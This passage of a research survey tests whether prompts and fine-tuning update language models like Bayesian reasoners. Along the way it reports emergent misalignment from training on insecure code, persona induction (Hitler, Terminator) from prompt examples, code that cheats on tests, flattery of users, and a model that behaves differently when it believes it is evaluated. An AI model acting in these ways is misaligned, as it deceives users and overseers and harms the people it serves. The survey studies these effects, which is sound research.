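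## Whether the same data teaches the same thing in a prompt and in training

If a prompt and a training run both update the same distribution over latent concepts, the same examples should lead a model to the same conclusions either way, including on questions the examples don't cover. Experiments with personas often roughly match this prediction, although some persona data that works in training has no effect in a prompt. Experiments with newly learned facts mostly don't match it.

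### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned language models on coding tasks. In the training data, the assistant writes code with security flaws that the user did not ask for, and gives no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

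Many other kinds of data have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports it in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in several narrow fields, but not after good advice in the same fields. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found it after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on popular tastes.

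In the most informative control, the assistant writes the same kind of insecure code, and the only change is that the user asks for it for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in models trained on this data.

Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this request. An unrequested flaw is evidence of malice, whereas someone who writes flawed code on request is only following instructions. If a benign assistant writes insecure code by mistake in 5% of tasks and a malicious one writes it in 50%, each unrequested flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 10. If both would comply with an explicit request 95% of the time, a requested flaw leaves the odds unchanged.

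The small mixture model used earlier to compare gradient descent with Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. There, the gradient for each concept was its posterior minus its prior. For a persona $c$ and an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, that is $p(c \mid x, y) - p(c \mid x)$. Training therefore changes a persona's weight only to the extent that the answer adds information about the persona beyond what the prompt provided. The difference is zero if every persona would give the same answer to that prompt, as with the explicit request, or if the prompt already determines the persona. For example, if malice has a probability of 10% given the prompt and an unrequested flaw raises it to 53%, the gradient is 0.43. If the prompt already puts malice at 99%, the same flaw raises it to 99.9% and the gradient is only 0.009.

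### Inoculation as a test

Inoculation prompting uses this effect on purpose. Developers request the unwanted behavior in an extra line of the training prompts, and remove that line when they use the model. The Bayesian account predicts that the model will learn less of the behavior than it would without the line, even though the training answers are identical.

Tan and colleagues added one such line, which described the model as malicious, to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment on all three, but the models still learned the narrow behavior. A placebo line that had nearly the same wording as an effective one but did not mention flawed code did not help. The method also works for traits with no moral content. A model trained on answers in capitalized Spanish, with a line saying that it always speaks Spanish, later answered in English but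 still often used capitals.

Another of their experiments shows that the line works through its meaning. They taught a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. Naming Alice in the training prompts then protected the model from learning to write in capitals, but the same line did nothing for a model that had not learned about Alice. This would be hard to explain without some internal link between characters and their behavior.

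Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested inoculation in four settings, including code that cheats on its tests and flattery of users who make mistakes. It reduced the bad behavior in each and mostly preserved the useful skill. Prompts that brought out the behavior more strongly before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four comparisons.

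Tan and colleagues interpret such results in terms of surprise. If the line makes the answer likely, the training loss is already low, so training changes the model little. This differs slightly from the Bayesian explanation, because an answer can be surprising without being evidence about the persona. Surprise poorly explains one result from Wichers and colleagues, in which none of the lines made the base model Qwen 2 7B cheat before training, yet the lines still protected it. However, a line could make cheating somewhat less surprising without making it common enough to appear in samples.

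Some results fit neither explanation. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made one line much less effective, though the two mean nearly the same thing. It is also unclear why unpopular taste should be evidence of malice. After seeing the result, Tan and colleagues suggested that the model perceives malign intent in these answers, but nobody measured whether it did before training.

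### Misbehavior that depends on the context

Dubiński and colleagues found that several apparent fixes for the misbehavior leave it in place under certain conditions. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture, and asked the eight general questions from the original study. They then asked the questions again with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

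| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | With the Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training order made little difference to this pattern. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and also suppressed misalignment on the plain questions, but it still returned when the prompt looked like code.

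A single posterior over Assistant personas can't produce these numbers, because a request for Python formatting is weak evidence about anyone's character. The weights must depend on the context, as in the earlier example where a model switches from Alice to Bob when the Olympics come up. A Bayesian learner could still behave this way, because a character who sabotages code but is otherwise helpful explains the mixed data better than one who is malicious everywhere. It is still odd that the misbehavior in code-like contexts goes far beyond bad code.

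GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control still becomes misaligned when the test questions include cues from the training prompts. Inoculated models behave similarly, and even a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) with the *opposite* meaning to the inoculation line can set off the misalignment if its form is similar. The Bayesian explanation fails here, because it implies that the line should matter through its meaning. Inoculation seems to prevent the general change in persona but leave a narrower association between the form of the prompt and misbehavior.

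### Narrow examples in the prompt

Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on harmless facts from Hitler's life, such as his place of birth and favorite music, makes it adopt his whole persona. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues directly tested whether such facts have the same effect in a prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. They used 100 answers for each measurement.

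Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts and almost always after 15. The curve had the S-shape that the formula from Bigelow and colleagues predicts. On five unrelated questions, about gender roles and ruling the world for example, the model's alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions it fell only from 91 to 74. Other models differed a good deal:

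- GPT-4.1 adopted the identity in about 90% of answers at most, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.
- Qwen3 Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant.
- For a persona based on the villain of *The Terminator*, the order reversed. GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44% of the time after one example and 70% to 79% with more, while Llama reached about 30% after 32.

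A prompt alone can produce the broad shift that training produces, at least for famous characters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow examples in a prompt made models broadly misaligned.

Berczi and colleagues then combined the two routes by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts and filling the prompt with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. After two passes through the training data, the model claimed the false identity 71% of the time, and these answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it claimed the false identity 99% of the time, and the answers recovered 14%.

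A fixed shift in log-odds accounts for this fairly well. If alignment follows identity, a prompt that closes 68% of the gap from a starting rate of 71% subtracts about 2.1 from the log-odds. The same shift closes only 7% of the gap from a starting rate of 99%, and 13% from 98%. The measurement can't reliably distinguish 98% from 99%, so the result is consistent with the idea that training sets a prior and the prompt adds evidence.

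But the rise from 71% to 99% is awkward for the Bayesian account, because the later passes repeated the same 90 facts, and rereading a fact gives a Bayesian no new evidence. A defender has to say that each pass makes only part of the update the facts justify. That is reasonable for gradient descent, but it means the number of examples no longer measures how much evidence the model has absorbed.

The archaic bird names are harder to explain. Fine-tuning on them made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century, but when Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 such examples in a prompt, they saw essentially no shift. Facts about German cities and Israeli dishes, which had also shifted the model's behavior in training, failed to do so in a prompt. The researchers suggest that a prompt can only bring out a coherent character that is common in pretraining text, and that bird names don't point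 to one. But if no latent concept links old bird names to the nineteenth century, reweighting latent concepts should not have produced the link in training either.

The defender's better reply is that the concept exists but has a low prior, and that later demonstrations count for so much less than earlier ones that 90 are too few. This may be right, but then the number of demonstrations needed to match a given amount of training would vary with the data. A handful of biographical facts in a prompt changed GPT-4.1 as much as two passes of training on 90 did, whereas 90 bird names in a prompt had less effect than training on bird names.

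It is also unclear what the prompted models are doing. A reader who tried to repeat the experiment on Llama found that the model often remarked that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too and that persona adoption from a prompt is "largely role-play", while their early results suggest that fine-tuned models take on the persona more fully. If so, the prompt may give the model evidence about what the user wants, while training gives it evidence about who the Assistant is. Both curves could then follow Bayes' rule without sharing a posterior.

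### Misbehavior and distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from nearby examples and can be explained without a persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each test prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model misbehaved most on the test prompts closest to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

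They then compared training on insecure code with two ways of prompting the original model, using 2,000 everyday prompts and four models.

| Source of misbehavior | Correlation with distance from the code data | Range across models | Average harmfulness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 27.7 |
| System prompt asking for evil behavior | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 | 49.9 |
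| Eight demonstrations of evil answers | 0.43 | about 0 to 0.77 | 17.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Their comparison doesn't establish this because the data are not matched. The eight demonstrations were openly evil answers to general questions, so there is no reason to expect their effect to fade with distance from insecure code. The relevant measure would have been distance from the demonstrations.

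The fine-tuning result is a problem for the persona account even on its own. If training had raised one persona's weight everywhere, harmfulness should depend on what that persona would say to each prompt, and resemblance to the training data should not matter in itself. The reported correlation is somewhat inflated because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the layer where it was strongest. Still, the result agrees with what Dubiński and colleagues found by adding cues to the prompt.

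Format also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A defender of the Bayesian account can say that a function returning bad advice is weaker evidence of malice than bad advice given to a patient. But it is harder to explain why insecure code should be weaker evidence when the assistant recommends it in conversation.

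### Facts that models use in context but miss after training

The clearest evidence that prompting and fine-tuning don't produce the same update comes from experiments on learning facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then scored its answers to multiple-choice questions.

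One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always puts the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The test gives the description and offers four names. The model nearly always chose the right name when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost never did after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. For other celebrities, the training text had also put descriptions before names, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the question.

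The other tests also favored the prompt, but less strongly. In one, the model had to infer from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. It made some of these inferences correctly after fine-tuning, but many more when the data was in the prompt. The prompt had a moderate advantage in a larger invented world, which had 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right there, probably because other facts in the data also supported the answer. Both methods did badly on categories for which the data gave only one fact.

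Pure reweighting does not predict this difference. Under Bayes' rule, new data affect the forecast only through the posterior over latent concepts, which is the same whether the data arrive in a prompt or in training. The model's success in context shows that, in its pretrained distribution, a text that says Barrington directed the film also implies that the film's director is Barrington. If fine-tuning only reweighted that distribution, learning the fact in one direction would also have taught the model the other. Instead, fine-tuning raised the probability of the training words in the positions where they appeared.

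Slow learning does not explain this result well, because a partial update would put accuracy on the reversed question between chance and perfect, and the model scored far below chance.

Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap by putting the training set in a language model's prompt, having the model write rephrasings, reversals and further deductions, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as putting the data in the prompt, and often better. The additions contain only information already implicit in the originals, so an ideal Bayesian would have gained nothing from them. A model trained by gradient descent evidently doesn't make these inferences during training, even when it can make them from data in its prompt.

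The experiments were limited to one model, from 2024, and for the largest datasets the prompt held only an eighth of the documents. Nonsense words may also have lowered performance in context, in which case the true gap is larger. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues had warned that earlier comparisons of the two methods used models of different sizes, which could create a gap by itself, but these experiments used the same model for both.

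The difference between learning from context and learning in weights varies between transformers. According to *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, networks trained on simple artificial data generalize from context mainly by comparing examples and from weights mainly by rules. Networks pretrained on natural language also follow rules in context, and larger ones do so more. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models*, by Lee, Sabran and Saxe, tracks both methods over the course of learning and also finds that their inductive biases differ.

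### When training on statements does change behavior

Defenders can point to cases where training on plain statements has wide effects. The model trained on text about an assistant named Pangolin answered in German when told to be Pangolin. Marks and colleagues describe a similar result by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes) to Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

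These results may be compatible with the failed reversals. In the Pangolin experiment, the test supplies the name and the model has to produce the description, the same order as in training. The training set also contained many paraphrases, much like the additions that closed the gap for Lampinen and colleagues. A stricter test would ask the model, while it answers in German, which assistant it is. The answer "Pangolin" should become more likely if training installed a belief about a character, but stay at chance if it installed only an association from name to description.

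Training sometimes supports reasoning in both directions. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pairs of numbers, $x$ and $f(x)$, without stating the function. For simple functions such as $x + 14$ and $3x + 2$, the model could then define $f$ in Python, compose it with other functions and invert it. The model seems to have inferred a latent concept from its training data.

The findings could be reconciled if reweighting works for concepts the model already has. Adding 14 and subtracting it again are both familiar operations, so training only has to select them. A fact about an invented director is new, so training has to build it. This explanation is plausible and would preserve the theory for familiar tasks and personas. But it would also mean that prompts and training don't work alike in general, because the same model handles the invented director easily in a prompt. It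 also makes the bird names result more puzzling, since the model is surely familiar with the nineteenth century.

### What a matched experiment would need

On easy tasks the two methods can look interchangeable. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the same word and number pairs either as demonstrations or as fine-tuning data. These are the average accuracies over six tasks, such as antonyms and doubling a number:

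| Examples | In the prompt | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 70.4% | 68.1% |
| 8 | 85.1% | 81.2% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 87.9% | 86.3% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 89.8% | 90.5% |

Fine-tuning does worse than prompting with few examples but catches up by 32 examples. The two no longer perform similarly when the test questions are worded differently from the training examples. Across five new wordings, models fine-tuned on 16 examples scored between 17% and 30%, while the model without fine-tuning scored 80% with 16 demonstrations in its prompt. Those demonstrations also used the new wording, which gave that model an advantage.

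Skianis and Likas also had AI systems edit the small model's weights directly, and an edited model without demonstrations did about as well as the original with eight. The gains from editing and from demonstrations did not add together. A single demonstration lowered the edited model's accuracy by 5 to 18 points, and further demonstrations restored it.

Two models can therefore be equally accurate on the trained task without having learned the same thing. A better test would match them on that task and compare the rest of their behavior. Suppose only two personas matter. The malicious one gives a harmful answer to question A 80% of the time and to question B 40% of the time, and the benign one never does. If the malicious persona has weight $w$, the rates are $0.8w$ and $0.4w$, so A should produce twice as many harmful answers as B for any weight above zero. If demonstrations gave rates of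 40% and 20%, and training gave 40% and 2%, no single weight could describe the trained model.

The experiment would use one base model, to limit role-play, and one set of narrow examples in one format. Researchers would give some copies between 1 and several hundred examples in the prompt, and train others on the same examples for varying numbers of steps. They would pair prompted copies with trained copies that show the narrow behavior equally often on new cases, then compare their answers to a few hundred other questions that vary in how closely they resemble the examples. They would choose those questions beforehand and use the same format for both groups.

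The data should include at least insecure code with and without a request, the bird names, and invented facts with reversed questions. If paired prompted and trained models gave the same answers on all three, that would be very strong evidence for a shared update. Present evidence suggests they would differ on the invented facts. It is unclear whether they would agree on the persona data, where the main thing to check is whether misbehavior fades in the prompted models as questions become less like the examples, as it does in the trained ones.

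## Whether models' predictions obey the rules of probability

Researchers can test the Bayesian account without guessing what the latent concepts are. If the order of a list of observations carries no information, the forecasts of any Bayesian who knows this must satisfy certain equations, whatever the prior. Researchers can check whether a model satisfies these equations using only its forecasts.

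### What coherence requires of a coin forecaster

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. Tosses of a coin with unknown bias are an example. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the bias gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The factors for tails-heads-heads are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4, which also multiply to 1/12.

De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. Any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as a mixture of independent draws,

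$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i \mid \theta)\; \pi(d\theta),$$

for some prior $\pi$ over a hidden variable $\theta$. A forecaster that consistently ignores order therefore makes the same forecasts as some Bayesian, even if it contains nothing that corresponds to $\theta$. The urn and the coin described earlier are a case of this. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls a transformer "in-context exchangeable" if its forecasts ignore order in this way, and notes that the theorem applies only to such transformers.

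The martingale property follows from exchangeability and is easier to test. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the forecast for heads is 8/12. Now let the forecaster sample the next toss from its own forecast and treat it as real. With probability 2/3 it samples heads and the forecast rises to 9/13, and with probability 1/3 it samples tails and the forecast falls to 8/13. The average is

$$\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac23,$$

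which is where it started. An invented toss says nothing about the coin, so it should not move the forecast on average.

The property is weaker than exchangeability. Consider a forecaster that keeps counts $a$ of heads and $b$ of tails, and multiplies both by some $\gamma < 1$ before adding each new toss. Its forecast is $p = a/(a+b)$, and after a toss of its own the average forecast is

$$\frac{\gamma a + p}{\gamma(a+b) + 1} = p.$$

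This forecaster passes the martingale test exactly, even though it gives recent tosses more weight and its predictions therefore depend on the order of the tosses. The test therefore cannot detect this kind of fading memory.

### The martingale tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested six models released between 2020 and 2023: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 with 2.7 and 170 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used three kinds of artificial data:

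- Coin tosses, written as 1s and 0s, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a 1.
- Numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- Patient records listing fever and diagnosis for an invented disease, which affects 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without.

The prompts stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed. For the coins and numbers, the model read 20, 50 or 100 observations and then generated a continuation half or twice as long. Falck and colleagues sampled 200 continuations per setting and checked two consequences of the martingale property. The average should be the same in both halves of a continuation, and a sampled value should be no more closely related to the next value than to later ones. They ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian forecaster to get 95% intervals for each statistic, which hardly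 depended on the forecaster's prior.

In the coin experiments, most models stayed within the intervals for 25 further tosses after observing 50, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 further tosses. In an extra test with 1,000 further tosses, the open models deviated more severely, and the share of 1s kept rising. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its forecasts in response to data it made up.

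On the normal data with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated within 50 further numbers. GPT-3.5's predictions were not properly Bayesian either, because its samples had a variance of 0.71, and a Bayesian who knows that the data have variance 1 must make forecasts with a variance of at least 1. Models often passed the short test when the mean was 0. The task is harder than the coin task because each number takes several tokens. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated.

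In a last test, Falck and colleagues estimated each model's uncertainty about a coin's bias from how much its continuations differed. A Bayesian's uncertainty should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tosses seen, so four times as many tosses should halve it. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few tosses. GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

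GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models in the study, and they did worst overall. This fits the earlier point that the log-loss argument for Bayesian forecasts applies only to pretraining. But two models from one company are weak evidence, and GPT-3.5 did best on the normal data.

Falck and colleagues have good evidence against a Bayesian account that treats the observations as exchangeable, but they conclude more broadly that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. A Bayesian who suspected the coin might change could reasonably expect the hundredth toss to differ from the next one. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden Markov models in Xie and colleagues' theory are not strictly exchangeable. However, dropping exchangeability to defend a Bayesian theory also removes the simple sum of evidence that made its predictions about prompt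 length possible.

### Errors that build up and errors that fade

Falck and colleagues anticipate another defense, that small errors compound. If a model departs from Bayesian forecasting with probability $p$ at each step, the chance of at least one departure in $m$ steps is $1-(1-p)^m$. For $p = 1\%$, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Compounding could explain why models passed the short coin tests and failed the long ones. It explains the results on normally distributed data less well, because most models failed there within 50 numbers, even after the researchers removed outlying continuations.

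Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the prompt, and read the exact probability of every option from the model. In a Llama example, the average forecast drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

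The settling is some evidence for the Bayesian account, but a model that copied its own recent answers would settle too. By itself, the instruction to answer repeatedly also cut Llama's accuracy on a test of common sense from 78% to 50%. Adding the five starting answers brought it back to 78%.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to make their early forecasts match their later ones. This greatly reduced the drift but did not always make the probabilities better calibrated. For example, a forecaster that always gives a coin a 90% chance of heads satisfies the martingale property but can still be badly wrong.

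### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and ask how much the violations cost. (The figures here come from the 2026 revision.) Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of those forecasts over orderings. Then

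$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q)}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{J}_{\text{cost of using one ordering}},$$

where $J$ is never negative. Suppose the right forecast is 0.7 and a model gives 0.6 for one ordering and 0.8 for another. The average is exactly right, so the first term is zero, but someone who uses a single ordering still loses about 0.036 bits per prediction.

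Given 256 observations, the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters had a loss 0.020 bits per coin toss higher than the Bayesian forecast, and the model with 14 billion had a loss 0.011 bits higher. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. When there were few observations, the models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies, which give zero probability to any outcome not yet seen.

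These losses are small, but so is the benefit of further tosses by that stage. By the earlier formula for a smooth family of tasks, an exact Bayesian's remaining uncertainty about the coin adds only about 0.003 bits of loss after 256 tosses. The smaller model's extra loss is about seven times that. Its forecasts are as good as those of an exact Bayesian who has seen about 30 tosses, so the model fails to use most of the evidence.

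Much of the order effect comes from positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in a transformer's input. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each demonstration, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of 21, with only a small rise in loss. The same change badly hurt performance on a task where the first demonstration had a special role. A model needs to use order to read ordinary text, and evidently it doesn't fully stop using it when order is irrelevant.

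On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, reordering eight demonstrations changed the probability of the right answer by a standard deviation of only 0.016. Averaging over 16 orderings raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the claim that models are Bayesian "in expectation" is plausible for simple data, and ordering hardly matters for some practical tasks. But the claim is about an average over prompts that the user never sees, so it doesn't imply that the model's prediction for the user's own prompt is Bayesian.

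### Coin tosses and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that poor priors cause most of the errors. They asked several small open models to toss a coin, using 50 different wordings, and every model favored heads. Telling a base model the coin's bias made little difference, and it still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing it example tosses worked much better. Three noticeably improved its forecasts, although even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

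Gupta and colleagues then showed the models 100 tosses, the first 50 from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the rest from one with a 25% chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating gave curves of roughly the right shape but adapted too slowly to match the models. The forecaster with fading counts fit much better, and they estimated its $\gamma$ for each model. The total weight of past tosses in this forecaster approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, which measures its memory.

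| Model | $\gamma$, base | Memory in tosses | $\gamma$, instruction-tuned | Memory in tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as local Bayesian updating with a slight discount. But a memory of two tosses is more than a slight discount, and it would be a serious error if the coin's bias were fixed. The bias did change in this experiment, so a Bayesian who allowed for changes would also discount old tosses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model discounts them because it sensibly allows for changes or because it can't use old evidence.

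The prior also fades, losing weight with every toss regardless of the outcome. This is a problem for the reweighting account because the prior is no longer a fixed term.

A larger comparison, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), used coins whose probability of heads stays the same. It showed 100 tosses to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger models often went too far toward 0% or 100%. Poor priors alone would not cause this overshooting, since a prior's influence should fade as tosses accumulate.

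Samanta and colleagues also had models infer which of four types a film viewer belonged to and predict that viewer's next rating. Larger models identified the type more reliably, but their predicted ratings did not consistently improve. The posterior predictive requires both inferring the latent concept and predicting from it, so a model can have a good posterior over latent concepts and still predict poorly from it.

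### Newer models and explicit reasoning

Order effects persist in more recent models. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judge court cases over three rounds of evidence. The models' probabilities of conviction correlated moderately with the Bayesian probabilities but dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Prompting the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the effect. A Bayesian could partly justify such a drop, because a prosecutor who turns to weak evidence may have no stronger evidence left.

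*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* also reports order effects and updates larger than the outcomes justified. Given one true and one false biological hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rank the true one higher about three quarters of the time. But by squared error, their stated probabilities were not significantly better than always answering 50%. Rescaling the probabilities afterward corrected much of the miscalibration, so much of the error was in their scale rather than their ranking.

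Models that reason before answering can follow the rules of probability much more closely. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models' probabilities are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, if a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, bets on both at those prices cost 1.10 in total and return exactly 1. The researchers also invented protein classes and laboratory tests, so that models could not have learned the answers in pretraining, and calculated the correct posterior after each test result. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. When modern models reasoned first, they calculated exact posteriors where a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. They could also use code to closely approximate posteriors that have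 no formula.

This result is impressive, but it provides little evidence about in-context learning as Xie and colleagues meant it. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and runs a program is solving a statistics problem, much as a person would. The reweighting account concerns the forecasts a network makes without such a calculation, so the relevant results are the ones without reasoning.

Reasoning is also less helpful when there is nothing to calculate. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured models' confidence at the start and end of their reasoning about future events, contested opinions and academic papers. If the models were Bayesian, their initial confidence should not predict the direction of the change. It often did in the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4, and the change tended to reinforce the initial opinion. Where the outcome was known, forecasts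 tended to be less accurate when the reinforcement was stronger. However, another language model judged the confidence from the text, so part of the pattern could come from a habit of writing cautiously at first and firmly at the end.

### Training a model to be Bayesian

If pretraining leaves a model only roughly Bayesian, further training might make it fully Bayesian. Falck and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of tosses from coins with random biases. The model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the tests.

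*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a richer task in Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's tastes in price, duration, stops and departure time are hidden but fixed. One copy of the model had been trained on the user's true choices, and another on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, including the wrong ones.

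The copy trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the copy trained on true choices agreed 69% of the time. The original model agreed about a third of the time, which is the chance rate. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained copy, so fine-tuning can produce a model whose predictions barely depend on order, at least on the task it was trained on.

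The better copy was trained to agree with the Bayesian assistant, so its lead is not surprising. The internal evidence is more informative. Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to recover beliefs about the user's tastes from both copies' middle layers, and the recovered beliefs were more accurate in the Bayesian-trained copy. Transferring that copy's internal beliefs to the other raised the other's agreement with the Bayesian assistant, but not to the Bayesian-trained copy's own level. The copy trained on true choices had evidently learned less accurate beliefs and also used them less well.

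The log-loss derivation implies that training on true choices should eventually produce Bayesian forecasts as well. But true choices are noisier training data, because two users can behave identically for three rounds and then choose different flights, whereas the Bayesian assistant would recommend the same flight to both. The advantage of Bayesian fine-tuning may therefore be that it needs less data. If so, models' forecasts may not be Bayesian on rare kinds of prompts, for which pretraining may never supply enough examples.

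### How much incoherence the account can tolerate

The reweighting account mainly needs to predict how many demonstrations it takes to offset a change in the prior. It can still do this if models' predictions modestly violate the rules of probability, but it needs a stated tolerance for such violations, preferably in log-odds.

In the earlier worked example, safety training lowered the log-odds of the target task by 6.9, and each demonstration raised them by 1.1. If reordering a prompt shifted the log-odds by 0.1, the number of demonstrations needed would change by about 0.1. A shift of 3.5, about half the effect of the training, would change the number by about three.

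Shifts of both sizes occur in practice. The MMLU result corresponds to a log-odds shift of less than 0.1 for probabilities in the middle of the range. In the many-shot experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, moving a single refusal from the start of the prompt to the middle shifted the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.6. Moving it to the end shifted them by about 3.5, though that comparison is less clean.

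How closely a model's predictions must follow the rules of probability depends on their use. Falck and colleagues want to read a model's uncertainty from its continuations, so they accept only errors that shrink faster than $1/n$. Predicting whether a persona will appear requires less precision. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, a graded measure used in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), may suit this purpose better. It compares each change in a model's log-odds with the change implied by the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis.

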